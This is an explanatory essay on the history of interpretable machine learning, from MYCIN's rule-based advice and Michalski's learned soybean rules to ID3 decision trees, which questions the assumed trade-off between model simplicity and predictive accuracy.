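# Early interpretable models and the assumption that interpretability requires simple models

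## What it meant for a model to be interpretable before deep learning

An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read to see how it reaches a prediction. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and a formula that adds a few weighted numbers. Researchers in statistics and artificial intelligence built such models for decades before deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over much of the field after 2012. Many came to believe that a model must be small for people to understand it, and that small models predict less well than large ones.

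A predictive model is a procedure that turns a description of a case into a prediction. The description consists of features, which are recorded properties of the case, such as a patient's age. (Older papers call these "attributes" or "descriptors".) A person can write the procedure by hand, or a computer can fit it to data using a training algorithm, which adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the recorded outcomes of past cases.

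Take an invented population of 2,000 people, with flu as the outcome:

| Group | People | Share who caught flu |
|---|---|---|
| Old, vaccinated | 800 | 12% |
| Old, not vaccinated | 200 | 15% |
| Young, vaccinated | 200 | 2% |
| Young, not vaccinated | 800 | 5% |

A linear model starts from a base figure and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each feature. The best fit to these people is a base risk of 5%, plus 10 percentage points for being old and minus 3 for being vaccinated. The predicted risk for an old, vaccinated person is therefore 5 + 10 − 3 = 12%, which matches the table. The predictions for the other three groups match too.

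A computer could match past cases perfectly by storing each one with its outcome, so a good match is little evidence that a model will predict new ones well. Researchers therefore hold some cases back (the test set) and fit the model to the rest (the training set). Test error is the share of test cases the model predicts wrongly.

Test error can be a crude measure. In a fresh population with the same rates, 170 of the 2,000 people would catch flu. No group's risk is close to one half, so the best yes-or-no forecast is "no" for everybody. That forecast is wrong 8.5% of the time, and the linear model cannot improve on it. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The flu model scores about 0.65, so it ranks people by risk better than guessing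 does, which its test error doesn't show.

### What early researchers asked of a learned model

Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, traces the worry that people may not be able to follow a learned model back to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In the 1980s, by Bau's account, researchers first responded by setting aside the kinds of model that people could not read, including neural networks, and working with kinds that people could read.

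The demand was strongest in work on expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge and give advice from it. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, made explanation part of the definition. He wrote in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) that a program that decides well but cannot justify its decisions in terms an expert can relate to might be valuable software, but it "belongs to some other category". When a computer had learned rules from examples, Michie wanted the expert to say whether they made sense to her and whether she could check them in her head.

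Michie had practical reasons for asking. A chess master had found one fast and accurate learned decision tree "completely opaque", and Michie did not want such software controlling nuclear power stations or missile warning systems. For less critical uses, Michie was willing to accept a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow. Experts could also adopt readable rules as reference material, as a plant pathologist did with computer-learned rules for soybean diseases.

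Ryszard Michalski, whose group in Illinois had produced the soybean rules, made comprehensibility part of a theory of learning. Michalski (1983), in *A theory and methodology of inductive learning*, described learning as a search through symbolic descriptions, starting from examples that a teacher supplies. Michalski's comprehensibility postulate says that the resulting descriptions should resemble those a human expert might give of the same cases and be easy for an expert to understand. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, note that Michalski called adherence to the postulate "crucial" and expected learned descriptions to "bear similarity to human knowledge representations". The standard is similarity to an expert's description, which might be long or short. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe, however, that later researchers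 seldom did more with the postulate than treat "comprehensible" as a synonym for "simple".

Michie went further and made the reader's performance the test. Michie's scheme judged machine learning on two axes, the accuracy of predictions and the comprehensibility of what the machine had learned, and in 1988 it gained three grades, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, set out as follows:

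- The weak criterion asks only that a system predict better as it receives more data.
- The strong criterion asks in addition that the system state what it has learned in symbolic form.
- The ultra-strong criterion asks that the system teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied the training data alone.

The two axes are independent. Nothing in the scheme implies that a gain on one costs anything on the other.

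The ultra-strong criterion went untested for almost thirty years, largely because nobody had a working measure of comprehension. Muggleton and colleagues adapted one from school reading tests. They defined a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly. They then gave 22 cognitive science students examples of fictitious chemical reactions and asked them to work out which pairs of substances were linked by a heat-releasing reaction. One student found the rule. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After they read four short rules that a learning program called Metagol had derived from the same examples, their average rose to 5.24. Practice does not seem to explain the rise, since a separate group of 21 who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33, which was not statistically different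 from 5.24. Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The demonstration is fairly narrow, because the students already knew logic and the programming language of the rules, and they had only four rules to read.

By then most of the field had dropped the second axis, comprehensibility. Under Tom Mitchell's textbook definition from the 1990s, which many students still learn, a program learns if its performance at a task, on some stated measure, improves with experience. This is close to Michie's weak criterion. Muggleton and colleagues attribute the change to convenience, since researchers could measure accuracy more readily than comprehensibility. They think it shifted the field towards statistical methods and away from symbolic ones.

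The word did remain in use in data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. When Usama Fayyad and colleagues defined that field in 1996, they asked for patterns that were valid, novel, useful and "ultimately understandable". Fürnkranz and colleagues judge that understandability has received the least attention of these qualities, because researchers assumed that any tree or set of rules was understandable. Yves Kodratoff had complained in 1994 that the concept was ill-defined and had called for objective definitions, but it was still ill-defined twenty years later.

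### Three senses of transparency

The most widely used attempt to sort out the meanings of "interpretable" came after deep learning had arrived. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people ask for an interpretable model when a good test score leaves out something they care about. In an example from the later journal version, the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs, so a classifier might learn to label anything orange a basketball and still do well on pictures held back from the same set.

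Lipton distinguishes transparency, meaning some understanding of how a model works, from post hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the model's behaviour after training. Transparency has three senses. A model has simulatability if a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It has decomposability if a person can explain in plain words what each part of it (every input, number and calculation) means. A training method has algorithmic transparency if people understand it well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will always settle on a single best answer. Michie's question of whether the expert can check the rules in her head is roughly about simulatability, and his question of whether they make sense to her is roughly about decomposability.

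The flu model shows that a model can be interpretable in some senses and not in others. Suppose nobody had recorded age. The best fit to vaccination alone is a base risk of 7%, plus 3 points for being vaccinated. A child can work through this model, and least squares, the standard fitting method, provably has one best answer here. Now suppose the data came with anonymous column names, so the model reads "7%, plus 3 points if feature 17 is present". The arithmetic and the fitting method are as clear as before, so the model is still simulatable and algorithmically transparent. But it is not decomposable, because a reader can't tell what the 3 points are for. Lipton disqualifies models with anonymous features for this reason.

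Even with the feature's name restored, the weight can mislead. "Plus 3 points for being vaccinated" suggests that vaccination causes flu, but in every row of the table vaccination goes with a lower risk. The weight is positive because most of the vaccinated people are old, and old people catch flu more often. Lipton uses flu vaccination to warn that a linear model's weights can look intuitive and yet change sign depending on which other features the model includes.

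A model can also be too large for a person to work through even when its parts and training method are well understood, as with a linear model that has ten thousand clearly named features. Decision trees reach a prediction through a series of questions, so size matters less for any one case. A balanced tree with 1,024 end points needs only ten questions per case, and a person can trace a single prediction in a minute without understanding the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work a single prediction takes.

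Some later work borrowed the three senses without keeping them distinct. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The model with feature 17 is a counterexample under Lipton's definitions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the same three terms, but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical path from input to output can be inspected. Read literally, that would include a neural network of any size if its weights were published, whereas Lipton used deep learning as the example of a method without algorithmic transparency.

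A model can pass all three tests and still not be sensible. Fürnkranz and colleagues imagine one that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply this model, and anyone who reads it can see that it is nonsense. Being able to spot such nonsense is much of the reason people want to read models.

### Three claims about size

Lipton drew a conclusion from simulatability that cut against common usage: linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature. A deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. On this view size matters more than type, and three separate claims about size tend to run together:

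1. People can understand small models.
2. People can understand only small models.
3. Small models predict worse than large ones.

The trade-off assumption is the belief that a model people can understand must predict less accurately than one they cannot. The usual argument for it combines claims 2 and 3, and fails if either is false. Under claim 1, a researcher can call a short tree interpretable without showing it to anyone.

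Claims 1 and 2 are about people, so evidence for them has to come from people. For a long time there was hardly any. Michael Pazzani wrote in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) still found no generally accepted measure of interpretability. They report that the main objection to using size as a stand-in is that a reader's understanding of a model's contents can't be judged from its length.

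An earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues gives some support to the objection. They showed 78 students short logic programs that defined family relationships. The longest, for "great-grandparent", took up to eight rules, and 54 students could say what it defined. The program for "ancestor" took at most four, but one of its rules refers to the definition of "ancestor" itself, and only 32 students recognised it. It also came last in the session, so tiredness may have played a part. Small models may be easier to understand on the whole, but most readers can still fail to understand a short one.

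Whether claim 2 holds depends on what it means to understand a model. If it means working through the whole model by hand, the claim is close to true by definition, because human patience and memory set a limit. If it means knowing what each part does, the limit is much less obvious, since a person can study a hundred parts one at a time.

Claim 3 is about data, and facts about human minds are irrelevant to it. In the flu example, the model with age and vaccination gives every group its exact risk, so no larger model could predict better from those two features. Removing age makes the model smaller but lowers the AUC from about 0.65 to 0.55. Using a smaller model can therefore leave predictive performance unchanged or reduce it substantially, and the only way to find out which is to check the data. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that the most accurate models tend to be complex,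 but the evidence also came from particular datasets, and the result may differ on others.

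## Rule-based systems, written by experts or learned from examples

A rule states what to conclude when a case meets a condition. A single rule reads much like an ordinary sentence, so a specialist with no training in programming can agree with it or object. In the 1970s researchers began to build expert systems out of rules. The best known is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University wrote to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis.

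### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN grew to about 500 rules, drawn from specialists in infectious disease. William van Melle gives a typical one in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*: if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and unable to grow in oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

The program works backwards from what it has to find out, a method called backward chaining:

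1. It starts with a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and collects the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal.
2. It checks the conditions of each rule. If a condition depends on an unknown fact, that fact becomes a new goal, and the program goes back to step 1 with it.
3. When the rules cannot supply a fact, the program prints a question for the doctor. If the doctor doesn't know the answer either, the program ignores the rule that needed it.

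Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so every fact and most rules carry a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). To apply a rule, the program multiplies the lowest certainty among the rule's conditions by the rule's own factor. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive certainties *x* and *y*, the combined certainty is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). For example, certainties of 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A condition counts as met only if its certainty is above 0.2, a cut-off the builders added to spare doctors questions that could hardly affect the result.

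This arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are harder to interpret. The MYCIN team conceded in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book on the project, that a certainty factor mixes how likely a conclusion is with how much it matters to act on it. For instance, a rule about burn patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because that bacterium is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so a reader who takes the certainty factor for a probability will misread the rule.

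The exact values of the rules' factors turned out to matter little. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a 1979 test in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to the nearest fifth. Seven cases kept the same list of suspected organisms, and all ten kept the same treatment. Rounding to the nearest third left nine of the ten treatments unchanged, probably because one drug often works against many organisms.

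### Asking the program why and how

Whenever MYCIN printed a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of an answer. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, works through an example that begins at the fifteenth question of a consultation, which is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

When the doctor types WHY, the program prints the rule it is trying to apply, number 37, and shows which of the rule's conditions it has established and which remain. It has established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning able to grow with or without oxygen. It has yet to establish that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that is also true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

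The doctor types WHY again, and the program moves up one goal. It prints rule 3, which uses the family to identify the organism.

The doctor then types HOW to learn how the program established that the organism is facultative. The program replies that rule 27 gave this conclusion a certainty of 0.8, and gave 0.2 to the alternative that the organism cannot grow in oxygen. When the doctor types HOW again, about the Gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

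From these replies the doctor can work out the effect of her answer. Suppose she is sure of the laboratory results and that the patient fell ill at home. The weakest condition of rule 37 is then that the organism is facultative, which has a certainty of 0.8, so the program will put the certainty of Enterobacteriaceae at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The group could offer such replies with fairly little effort. Programmers had assembled the rules from a library of 60 standard parts, each with an English template, and the program recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. The replies also have an advantage over post hoc explanations, because the doctor sees the actual rule the program is using and does not have to trust a separate account of it.

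### What the rules left out

Clancey joined the project in 1975 and was puzzled by a short rule: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The words were all familiar, Clancey (1993) recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, but "I couldn't understand why the rule was correct."

Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to children because it settles in growing bones and permanently blackens their teeth. MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth, so a doctor who kept typing WHY would see more rules and goals, but never the medical reason for any of them.

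The gap became a practical problem when Clancey tried to turn MYCIN into GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reports being surprised at how little the WHY and HOW replies could help a student. A student who knows the reason for a rule can remember it more easily and can tell when to break it. For instance, a doctor may have to prescribe tetracycline to a young child with a life-threatening infection, even though the drug stains children's teeth.

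When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. An experienced doctor no longer goes through the steps between a child's age and the choice of drug because they are the same for every patient, not because the doctor is careless.

Some conditions in the rules were not medical evidence. One rule, which links alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis, requires the patient to be over 17. The rule's author put the age condition before the one about alcohol so that the program would not ask whether a small child drinks. Nothing in the rule distinguishes the age condition from medical evidence, so a reader could take it to mean that alcohol affects teenagers differently. The MYCIN team also admitted that statistical correlations, causes and definitions all looked alike in their rules.

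MYCIN's advice still did well in formal evaluations, although the team never ran its planned trial on hospital wards. Clancey found that a person can follow every step of a prediction without having grounds to accept it. In Lipton's terms, the tetracycline rule is simulatable, and each of its parts has a plain meaning, but neither property justifies the rule.

The finding also complicates the idea that smaller models are easier to understand. The tetracycline rule has only one condition, so making it clearer requires adding content rather than shortening it. Clancey wrote a program that added such content to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis by linking each rule to a stage of infection. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that drinkers have weak defences and can inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries bacteria to the lungs.

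### Learning rules from examples

Writing rules by hand was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, called getting knowledge out of experts the bottleneck of applied artificial intelligence. Michie reported that the problem looked worse after tests in Edinburgh, which found that the more complex a skill was, the less of it experts could put into words. But experts routinely train apprentices, mostly by showing them well-chosen examples. Michie and Michalski both wanted computers to learn rules from examples too.

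Michalski's method, which dates from 1969, is called AQ. Its task is to find rules that cover every positive case in the training data and no negative case. Take six invented plants, three of which have a certain disease:

| Plant | Weather | Stem | Leaves | Diseased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | Canker | Spotted | Yes |
| 2 | Wet | Canker | Clean | Yes |
| 3 | Dry | Sound | Spotted | Yes |
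| 4 | Wet | Sound | Spotted | No |
| 5 | Dry | Canker | Clean | No |
| 6 | Dry | Sound | Clean | No |

1. **Pick a positive case.** Start with plant 1.
2. **Generalise it without covering a negative case.** Plant 4 differs from plant 1 only in its stem, so the rule has to require a canker. Plant 5 also has a canker but differs in weather and leaves, so the rule has to require wet weather or spotted leaves as well. That leaves two candidates: "canker and wet weather" and "canker and spotted leaves".
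3. **Keep the best candidate.** The first covers plants 1 and 2, and the second covers only plant 1. Keep the first.
4. **Repeat with the positive cases that remain.** Only plant 3 is left. Plant 4 differs from it only in weather and plant 6 only in leaves, so the rule has to be "dry weather and spotted leaves". This excludes plant 5 too.

The two resulting rules fit all six plants. The user decides what "best" means in step 3. Here it meant covering the most positive cases, but a user who cares about Michalski's comprehensibility postulate could ask for the fewest conditions instead.

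### The soybean experiment

Soybean diseases gave Michalski's group a chance to compare learned rules with rules that experts had written. The group built two sets of rules for diagnosing common soybean diseases in Illinois. For one set, plant pathologists described how they make a diagnosis and the group turned the descriptions into rules. For the other, a learning program worked from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, published these results in 1983 for 340 test cases:

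| | Learned rules | Experts' rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice right | 97.6% | 71.8% |
| Right disease among those offered | 100% | 96.9% |
| No diagnosis | 0% | 2.1% |
| Diseases offered per case, on average | 2.64 | 2.90 |

The experts' rules nearly always included the right disease among their suggestions, but they ranked it first much less often, which accounts for most of the 26-point gap.

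The group scored the two sets of rules differently. A plant rarely fit a rule perfectly, so the system calculated how well it fit, from 0 to 1. In both sets, it averaged the scores of conditions joined by "and". For alternatives joined by "or", it took the highest score in the experts' rules, but in the learned rules it combined their scores using MYCIN's formula for two supporting rules. The experts' rules also had a main part that counted for 80% of the score and a confirming part that counted for 20%. The system accepted a diagnosis only if it scored at least 0.65 under the experts' rules or 0.8 under the learned ones.

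One of the group's own examples shows how much the diagnosis depends on the scoring. A plant is diseased in August, with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves. It meets every main condition for powdery mildew and half the confirming ones, so that disease scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew scores 0.79, and the system offers both diagnoses because the scores are within 0.2 of each other. If the mildew is on the lower surface instead, powdery mildew falls below the minimum score and the system offers only downy mildew. A farmer could not predict either result from the text of the rules alone.

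The group tested scoring methods for each set of rules and used the one that worked best, so the difference in scoring does not obviously put the experts' rules at a disadvantage. But the percentages measure the rules and scoring together, and the rules alone might not differ by the same amount.

Michie gives different numbers. In his account, the learned rules got one of 376 test cases wrong (over 99% right), and the experts' rules scored 83%. Barry Jacobsen, the pathologist behind the experts' rules, worked hard to improve them and reached 93%, then gave them up for the learned ones. Michie's source was an earlier paper, *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning of Plant Disease*, by Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976).

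Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, later worked out how the two sets of cases are related, in notes that Bloedorn (1992) passed on in *Soybean data explanation*. The 376 cases cover 19 diseases. Dropping four of the diseases removes 36 cases and leaves the 340 that Michalski and Chilausky used in a 1980 paper. The missing cases cannot explain the whole difference in accuracy. Even if the experts' rules had got all 36 right, a score of 71.8% on the other 340 would rise only to about 74%, not 83%, so the rules or the scoring must have differed as well. Michie gives a single accuracy figure for each set of rules and does not explain what happened when the rules matched a plant to several diseases.

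Edwards also tried to score some of the experts' rules by hand and could not reproduce the published results. The public copy of the data contained contradictions, such as 39 plants with no canker but a recorded canker colour. Correcting these barely changed Edwards's own scores, so the contradictions probably do not explain the failure.

In both versions, the learned rules clearly outperformed the expert-written ones, even though the program had learned from diagnoses supplied by experts. The pathologists could evidently diagnose plants better than they could describe how they did it, as Michie's bottleneck argument predicts. The experiment provides little evidence about the trade-off assumption, because it compared only sets of rules and included no black box.

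The learned rules' higher accuracy did not make them more sensible to read. The learned rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives. One mentions purple seeds, but the other requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, so a plant with green seeds could satisfy it. Such a rule can work well as long as no other disease in the data fits that description. It describes what set the disease apart in one collection of plants, which may not be what a pathologist means by purple seed stain.

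### Fewer rules, sometimes with better predictions

Because AQ's rules must cover every positive case, the method may produce a separate rule for each error or odd case in the data. In 1986 Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15 and Its Testing Application*, tested what happens when most of the rules are thrown away. Using records from a cancer institute in Ljubljana, they learned rules from 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest.

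For diagnoses from images of the lymph system, keeping only the rule that covered the most patients for each diagnosis cut the number of rules from 12 to 4, and accuracy went from 81% to 82%. For predicting whether breast cancer would return, the same method cut the number of rules from 41 to 2, and accuracy rose from 66% to 68%. Five specialists tested on that task averaged 64%.

The third task was to locate a patient's original tumour among 22 possible sites. The same cut, from 104 rules to 20, lowered accuracy from 39% to 29%. Removing only the rules needed for a single patient left 42 rules and raised accuracy from 39% to 41%. Smaller models therefore did not predict worse on two of these datasets, and on the third the result depended on how many rules were removed.

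With so few rules left in the small sets, many patients match none of them, and the program then calculates which rule comes closest. Michalski and colleagues said openly that they intended part of a concept's meaning to lie in the method of interpretation. Someone tracing a prediction about breast cancer therefore needs the matching formula as well as the two rules.

Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995) describes a study by researchers at Oxford and the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, who had data on 55 drugs that block an enzyme in *E. coli*. They used inductive logic programming, a family of methods that learn rules about relations between things, to find rules for which of two drugs is more active. The program produced 59 rules, one of which predicts that drug A is better than drug B if A has a small, polar chemical group with certain bonding properties at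 position 3 and any group at position 4, while B has nothing at position 5.

The researchers picked out the features that came up most often and wrote seven consensus rules by hand. These were easier to understand than the original 59 and more accurate, at about 85% on drugs held back from the data. The learning programs on their own, including a neural network and a regression model, were about 67% accurate.

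This result is more direct evidence against the trade-off assumption than the soybean experiment, because the readable rules beat a neural network. But it comes from one study of 55 drugs, and Michie reports it second-hand. He does not say whether the researchers had seen the held-back drugs when they wrote the seven rules. If they had, the 85% is too high.

### What breaks as rules multiply

Van Melle named modularity as a main advantage of rules, meaning that an author could add, delete or change one without drastically affecting the rest. A reader who studies rules one at a time relies on the same property. MYCIN's history shows several ways modularity fails.

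Weak rules that support the same conclusion add up, so ten rules of strength 0.3 bring its certainty to 0.97. Two rules of strength 0.1 give 0.19, which is below the cut-off of 0.2 and counts as nothing, but a third raises the certainty to 0.27, which is enough for the conclusion to satisfy a condition in other rules. In 1976 Victor Yu, a doctor on the project, was writing meningitis rules with strengths as low as 0.05. Clancey objected that anyone who adjusted numbers in this range to improve the program's behaviour was no longer writing independent rules. Yu's supporters replied that he set the numbers by a consistent scale and did not adjust them afterwards. Another colleague, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system.

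Rules can also count the same evidence twice. A fever and a high white cell count both suggest a serious infection, but they often occur together, so the second finding adds less support than a separate rule gives it. The MYCIN team wanted some overlap between rules because test results are often missing, and left it to the rule writers to allow for it. A later analysis, *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, proved that MYCIN's method of combining evidence requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of one another once it is known whether the conclusion is true. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommended replacing certainty factors with belief networks, which are grounded in probability theory and let their writers record which facts depend on which.

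Logically equivalent rules can give different results. Suppose that any one of three findings supports a diagnosis with strength 0.5. An author can write this as one rule with "or" between the findings, or as three separate rules. For a patient with all three findings, the single rule gives 0.5 and the three rules together give 0.875.

A rule-based system's conclusions can also change while its rules stay the same. In MYCIN's early years, eight or nine rules could raise the certainty of a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then lower it to 0.199, just below the cut-off for accepting it. The team thought this was absurd and changed the formula for combining evidence in about 1977, after which the same evidence gave roughly 0.99. A doctor reading the rules would have seen no difference, because the formula was not part of them.

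The order of rules causes a different problem. MYCIN numbered its rules as people entered them and tried the rules for a goal in numerical order. It asked about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A student who looked for medical strategy in the order of the questions would be misled. Learned rules without an order, like those of AQ, avoid this problem but require a way to decide cases that match several rules or none. Another solution is a rule list, in which the first matching rule decides the case. Later researchers found ways to search for the best possible short list. Each rule in a list has the unstated condition that none of the rules above it applied, so the twentieth rule means little to someone who hasn't read the first nineteen.

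All this made large sets of rules hard to maintain. The meaning of terms drifted as authors added rules. In MYCIN, calling an organism "significant" came to mean both that there was evidence of infection and that the sample was uncontaminated. The program still gave correct answers, so no one had to sort out the two meanings. When Clancey reorganised the rules for a successor system, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the original authors to establish what particular rules and conditions were for. By 1978 Clancey and a colleague, Jim Bennett, had begun to treat the whole collection as a single design rather than as independent rules.

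## Decision trees, and the trees that experts could not read

A decision tree avoids two problems common in large sets of rules. Every case starts at the same test, the root, and each result leads either to another test or to a prediction. Each case therefore follows exactly one path, so the tree cannot give it conflicting predictions, and a reader can see the order of the tests. The tests and predictions are the tree's nodes, and the predictions are also called its leaves.

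The psychologist Earl Hunt published a method for growing decision trees from examples in 1966. In 1978 Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney and Hunt's former assistant, was visiting Stanford while Michie taught a graduate course there. Michie had brought a chess problem from Edinburgh that seemed too complex for ordinary programming. Quinlan solved it by extending Hunt's method into ID3, which by Michie's account became the basis of every commercially viable program for learning from examples.

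### How ID3 grows a tree

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, explains the method with 14 Saturday mornings, nine of which are suitable for some unspecified activity:

| Morning | Outlook | Temperature | Humidity | Windy? | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunny | Hot | High | No | No |
| 2 | Sunny | Hot | High | Yes | No |
| 3 | Overcast | Hot | High | No | Yes |
| 4 | Rain | Mild | High | No | Yes |
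| 5 | Rain | Cool | Normal | No | Yes |
| 6 | Rain | Cool | Normal | Yes | No |
| 7 | Overcast | Cool | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Sunny | Mild | High | No | No |
| 9 | Sunny | Cool | Normal | No | Yes |
| 10 | Rain | Mild | Normal | No | Yes |
| 11 | Sunny | Mild | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | Overcast | Mild | High | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | Overcast | Hot | Normal | No | Yes |
| 14 | Rain | Mild | High | Yes | No |

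ID3 picks one feature, splits the cases by its values, and then treats each smaller group in the same way. It stops splitting a group when all its cases have the same outcome. To choose the feature, it needs a measure of how mixed a group is, and it uses entropy. If a share *a* of the group is positive and a share *b* is negative, then

entropy = −*a* log₂ *a* − *b* log₂ *b*

Entropy is 0 when all the cases have the same outcome and 1 when they divide evenly. The information gain of a feature is the amount by which splitting on it lowers the entropy:

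gain = entropy of the whole group − Σ (share of cases in subgroup *i*) × (entropy of subgroup *i*)

For outlook, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Nine of the 14 mornings are suitable and five are not, so the entropy at the start is 0.940.
2. Two of the five sunny mornings are suitable, which gives an entropy of 0.971. All four overcast mornings are suitable, which gives 0. Three of the five rainy mornings are suitable, which gives 0.971 again.
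3. The weighted average is 5/14 × 0.971 + 4/14 × 0 + 5/14 × 0.971 = 0.694.
4. The gain is 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246.

The gains for the other features are 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so outlook becomes the root. The overcast group needs no further test. Humidity perfectly separates the sunny mornings, and wind perfectly separates the rainy ones. The finished tree has five leaves:

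- **Overcast:** suitable.
- **Sunny:** suitable if humidity is normal, unsuitable if it is high.
- **Rain:** suitable if there is no wind, unsuitable if there is.

Temperature does not appear in the tree, because the tree can sort all 14 mornings without it. Quinlan preferred simple trees partly for convenience and partly because, when two trees both fit the training data, the simpler one is more likely to reflect a real pattern. But ID3 chooses the best test at each step without considering later steps, so it may miss a simpler tree. Comparing every possible tree was feasible only for small problems, although later researchers found ways to search for the best one.

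Statisticians independently developed a similar method, which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984 as CART (classification and regression trees). CART usually measures how mixed a group is with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different outcomes. For the 14 mornings, the index is 1 − (9/14)² − (5/14)² = 0.459.

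CART always splits a group in two. Its best first split here separates the overcast mornings, with an index of 0, from the other ten, with an index of 0.5. This reduces the weighted average index by 0.102, to 0.357, whereas splitting on humidity would reduce it by 0.092. Both methods therefore split on outlook first, but their trees have different shapes.

### The tree that baffled a chess master

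Michie's problem concerned chess endgames in which one side has a king and rook and the other has a king and knight. In the first version, the program had to recognise positions where the knight's side is about to lose, meaning that whatever it plays, the opponent can reply by taking the knight or giving checkmate. A chess master sees this in a few seconds. Quinlan then tackled positions one move earlier, where the rook's side must find a move that forces such a loss. Masters can take half a minute over one of these and occasionally get it wrong.

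Quinlan worked out 49 features that describe a position. From 715 example positions, ID3 grew a tree of 177 nodes, of which 84 were tests, in 34 seconds. Quinlan also spent months writing the best conventional program he could for the same task. The tree was equally accurate and ran five times faster. (The 34 seconds leave out the considerable human work of choosing the features.)

This was the opaque tree that worried Michie. He writes that the chess master who saw it could make no sense of any part of it, "just a total blackout". Michie's group in Edinburgh repeatedly had the same problem with other chess trees, as did industrial partners with trees for finding faults in circuit boards and controlling industrial processes. These reports are anecdotes, since Michie does not say how many people read the trees or how anyone measured their understanding. But they come from people who wanted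 the method to succeed and were selling software based on it.

The master probably found the tree difficult because it had no recognisable ideas larger than a single feature. People had defined the features, and anyone who knows them can take a single position through the tree one test at a time. But ID3 chooses each test because it separates the remaining examples well, so the tests along a path need not add up to anything a player would recognise as a threat or a defence.

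Trees may also have to repeat tests to represent a rule that contains "or". Suppose a morning is suitable if A and B are true, or if C and D are true. A tree that starts with A has to test C and D when A is false, and again when A is true but B is false. The rule has four conditions, but the tree needs six tests and seven leaves. In a larger tree, the same few tests can appear in many places, and a reader has to notice the repetition.

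A simpler chess task shows that a tree can be much bulkier than the concept it represents. Michie describes an experiment in which a program had to classify positions with only two kings and a white rook as legal or illegal. Three short rules fully define an illegal position: the rook attacks the black king, the kings are adjacent, or two pieces share a square. A tree-growing program given 700 examples, described by the pieces' coordinates, scored no better than the 67% it could have got by always answering "legal".

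The experimenters then added 15 features, each the difference between two of the coordinates, and the trees' accuracy rose to about 98%. But each tree had 40 to 50 nodes, and Michie still called them bulky and opaque. Their opacity cannot have come from the concept, which any chess player can state in a sentence or two.

### Rebuilding a tree from concepts an expert could name

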